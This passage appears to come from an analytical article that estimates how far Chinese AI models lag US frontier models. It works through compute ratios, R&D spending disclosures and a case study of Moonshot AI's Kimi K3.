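To see what a single curve would predict, suppose that the leader's training compute grows by a factor g_C each year and that improvements in method multiply everyone's effective compute by g_A. A follower with 1/r of the leader's compute then has the capability that the leader had

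ln r/(ln g_C + ln g_A)

years ago. For g_C, the fivefold growth of frontier training compute is a reasonable value. For g_A, Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress works out at about 3.5 a year. If the follower had no access to newer methods, the second term would drop out and the lag would be longer.

The ratio r for early 2025 comes from an Epoch AI analysis, which found that the compute of the largest Chinese training runs was growing 2.9-fold a year, compared with 4.8-fold elsewhere. At 2.9-fold a year, Chinese developers needed about two years to reach the compute of the largest runs elsewhere, which implies a ratio of 2.9², or about 8.

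| Comparison | Compute ratio | Predicted lag, compute only | Predicted lag, shared methods | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs in China and elsewhere, January 2025 | 8 | 16 months | 9 months | 7 months (average since 2023) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 | 16 | 21 months | 12 months | about 7 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 | 119 | 36 months | 20 months | about 7 months |

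The measured lag in the last two rows is the time from the release of OpenAI's o3 to the release of Kimi K2 Thinking. o3 was the first American model clearly ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking.

Most of the apparent contradiction between a large compute gap and a short lag disappears once we account for both sides using newer methods. If they share the same methods, the 2025 ratio predicts a lag only two months longer than the average. In the comparison with GPT-5, however, a seven-month lag corresponds to a roughly fivefold difference in effective compute, while the estimated difference in training compute is sixteenfold, which leaves about a factor of three unexplained.

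That missing factor depends heavily on g_A. Mertens and colleagues measured g_A on one benchmark and excluded reasoning models, and all of the shared progress in their regression came before mid-2024. If methods improved tenfold a year in 2025, the predicted lag behind GPT-5 would be eight months, which would account for almost all of the actual lag.

The frontier formula predicts a loss gap of 0.043 nats between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5. Nobody can check this against the index, because index scores have no fixed conversion into nats.

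### Chips, research budgets and training runs

A "compute ratio" can compare two companies' or countries' total chips, their spending on research and development, or the compute used in their final training runs. The loss curve uses only the compute of the final run, but analysts more often know one of the other two.

Two Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these disclosures with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models, and with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI. The table lists the ratios calculated from these figures, along with the training compute of one 2025 model from each company, taken from Epoch AI's index data.

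| | OpenAI | MiniMax | OpenAI's lead | Z.ai | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending on R&D | $5 billion | $141 million | 35-fold | $216 million | 23-fold |
| Share for final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | – | 12.3% | – |
| Spending on final training runs | $480 million | $32 million | 15-fold | $27 million | 18-fold |
| Compute of one 2025 model (FLOP) | 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 4.3 × 10^24 (M1) | 15-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 (GLM-4.5) | 15-fold |

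Putting MiniMax's research spending into the loss formula would give a ratio more than twice as large as the correct one, which is the ratio for final runs. If both developers used the same recipe, the larger ratio would imply that OpenAI's reducible loss is 47% lower than MiniMax's, while the correct ratio implies 38%.

The close agreement between the last two rows is partly luck. OpenAI's spending figure is for 2024, while GPT-5 came out in 2025. The spending on final runs also covers several models, and MiniMax's includes Hailuo, a video generator. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, and OpenAI's lead in spending on final runs rises to 28-fold. Denain and Wu consider 12% a lower bound because they could not also subtract Hailuo's research costs.

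Research compute still affects the gap because developers use it to improve their training recipes. A follower that copies the leader's methods can spend a larger share of its compute budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Chip counts are the least useful measure for predicting loss. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that in 2024 Chinese buyers legally received about a million Nvidia chips and Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. An Ascend 910B is less than 40% as fast as Nvidia's H100, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Dozens of Chinese developers also share the supply and use much of it to serve users. So even if the United States has nine times China's AI compute, as Parrack estimates,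 the gap between two individual companies could be 15-fold or larger.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights ten days later. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that activates 16 of its 896 experts and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026). It has about three times as many total and active parameters as its predecessor, Kimi K2.

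Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), doesn't give the training compute or the number of training tokens. Moonshot also kept the training data private and published only how it collected the data, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes. The token counts of earlier Kimi models give a plausible range for K3. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI's compute estimate for Kimi K2.5 implies about 30 trillion in total. Training K3 on 15.5 to 30 trillion tokens would take 0.97 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3 to 6 times the compute of K2.

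Moonshot says K3's recipe is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces the gain to several changes. Three quarters of the attention layers use a method whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Each layer can also directly use the outputs of much earlier layers, and the model activates a smaller share of its experts for each token. The rest of the gain comes from better training and data.

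Moonshot's rivals also improved in the year between K2 and K3, so K3's 2.5-fold gain over K2 doesn't show that Moonshot has a better recipe than they do. At 3.5-fold a year, the field as a whole would have improved by more. But one figure measures training efficiency and the other a benchmark score, so the comparison doesn't show that Moonshot fell behind.

K3's rank depends on the test. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 scores 57.1 on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (59.9) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (58.9) score higher, while Claude Opus 4.8 (55.7) and the next open-weight model, GLM-5.2 (51.1), score lower. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first when people compared web pages written by different models. But on the hardest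 FrontierMath problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%.

The estimated lag therefore depends on the index. scaling01 calculated a lag of about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a preliminary score of 155.5 gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. At the growth rates used above, these lags correspond to effective compute gaps of about 1.4-fold and 3- to 3.5-fold. The Artificial Analysis index gives most of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to general ability.

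Both lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was at K3's current level. scaling01 also estimated a forward-looking lag, the time Chinese models will take to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to selected partners in April 2026. The trend for all leading Chinese models gives about 11 months from that date. A forward-looking lag is longer than a backward-looking one when the follower improves more slowly than the leader, so the two shouldn't be compared.

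### Why K3 is closer than its compute suggests

There is no reliable public estimate of the compute used to train Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the leading model was trained with as much compute as Grok 4, it used 27 to 52 times as much as K3. If both developers used the same methods, the formula would then put K3 14 to 17 months behind, about three times its lag on Epoch AI's index.

Several of the departures from the curve could account for the difference. Together they give

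apparent ratio = r · (m_L/m_F) · (s_L/s_F)/G.

Here r is the ratio of training compute, and m_L and m_F are the recipe multipliers of the leader and follower. s_L and s_F are the shares of their compute that remain effective after overtraining, a wrong split between model size and data, or repeated text. G is the follower's gain from rivals' outputs, expressed as a compute multiplier. We can estimate only the apparent ratio from benchmarks, and only roughly.

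With r = 27 and an apparent ratio of 3.5, the other factors have to reduce the lead by a factor of nearly eight. The scores fit three explanations of this difference equally well. Moonshot's recipe could be eight times as efficient as the leader's. Rivals' outputs could be worth a factor of four on these benchmarks, with the leader losing twice as much of its compute to overtraining. Or the leader's run could have been much smaller than Grok 4's. If it used only as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, r would be 3.5, the same as the apparent ratio.

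Some explanations are easier to check. Developers may have tuned their models for well-known public tests, which would make the lag look too short. Private tests can reveal this, and Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on them than closed models. Leaders may also have stronger models they haven't released, which would shorten the measured lag even if the follower had not become more efficient. Epoch AI gives this as a second reason its estimate may be too low.

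K3's size explains part of its improvement over earlier Chinese models. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi argues that distillation from Claude clearly contributed but is far from a full explanation, and that K3 may be about as good as one would expect of a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the essay, K3's preliminary Epoch score is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

K3's price is consistent with this view. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) stresses that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, didn't offer its model as a cheap substitute. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens. A model that approaches the frontier because it is large is weaker evidence against the compute curve than a small model that gets equally close.

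K3 may also have moved closer to the frontier by overtraining less. If it was trained on 15.5 to 30 trillion tokens, it had 150 to 290 tokens per active parameter, compared with 484 for K2. We can't tell from Moonshot's figure of 2.5 whether that gain already includes the effect of overtraining less.

Loss measurements could separate some of these explanations, because a better recipe or a better split lowers a base model's loss on ordinary text, while training on text from rivals' models hardly changes it. Researchers could take the base versions of K2, K3 and other open models, before any fine-tuning, and measure their bits per byte on text written after all of them were trained. If K3's loss were no lower than its compute predicts, its high scores would have to come from later training, including any on rivals' outputs. Researchers would need K3's token count to calculate its compute,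 and they would need access to its base version.
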